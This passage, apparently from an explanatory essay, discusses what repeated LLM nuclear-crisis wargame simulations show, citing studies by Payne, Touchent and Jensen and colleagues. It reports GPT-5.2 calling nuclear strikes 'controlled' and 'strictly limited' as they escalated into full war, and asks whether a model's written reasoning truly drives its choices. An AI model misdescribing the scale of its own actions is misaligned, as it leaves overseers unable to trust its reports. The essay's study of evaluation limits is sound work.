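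Models also leave a written record of their reasoning. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) counts this as an advantage over experiments with people, but does not claim that models behave like people or states. The record needs careful reading. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited" on the same turn that an accident escalated them into a full strategic war. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet rarely launched when its English reasoning contained moral words, but he could not tell whether the words influenced the choice or merely accompanied it.

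Some of the faults that repeated simulations expose would matter whatever a real nuclear war was like. A defence ministry could reject a model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and restraint the next from the same briefing, even without knowing the right answer to the crisis. It would also have reason to worry if switching from English to Japanese changes the model's advice. A simulation can therefore disqualify a model even if it can't show that the model is safe.

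Newer models may well do better, and developers can train them to avoid the faults that testers find. The studies so far cannot show whether Claude Sonnet has become more restrained, because Payne tested version 4, Jensen and colleagues tested version 4.5 and Touchent tested version 4.6, each with a different game. Developers who train a model on known scenarios also run into Parnas's problem. If a model never launches in 3,000 runs of a scenario, its true launch rate in that scenario is probably below 1 in 1,000. Its rate in a real crisis could be very different, because the briefing would describe events that no tester had thought to include.
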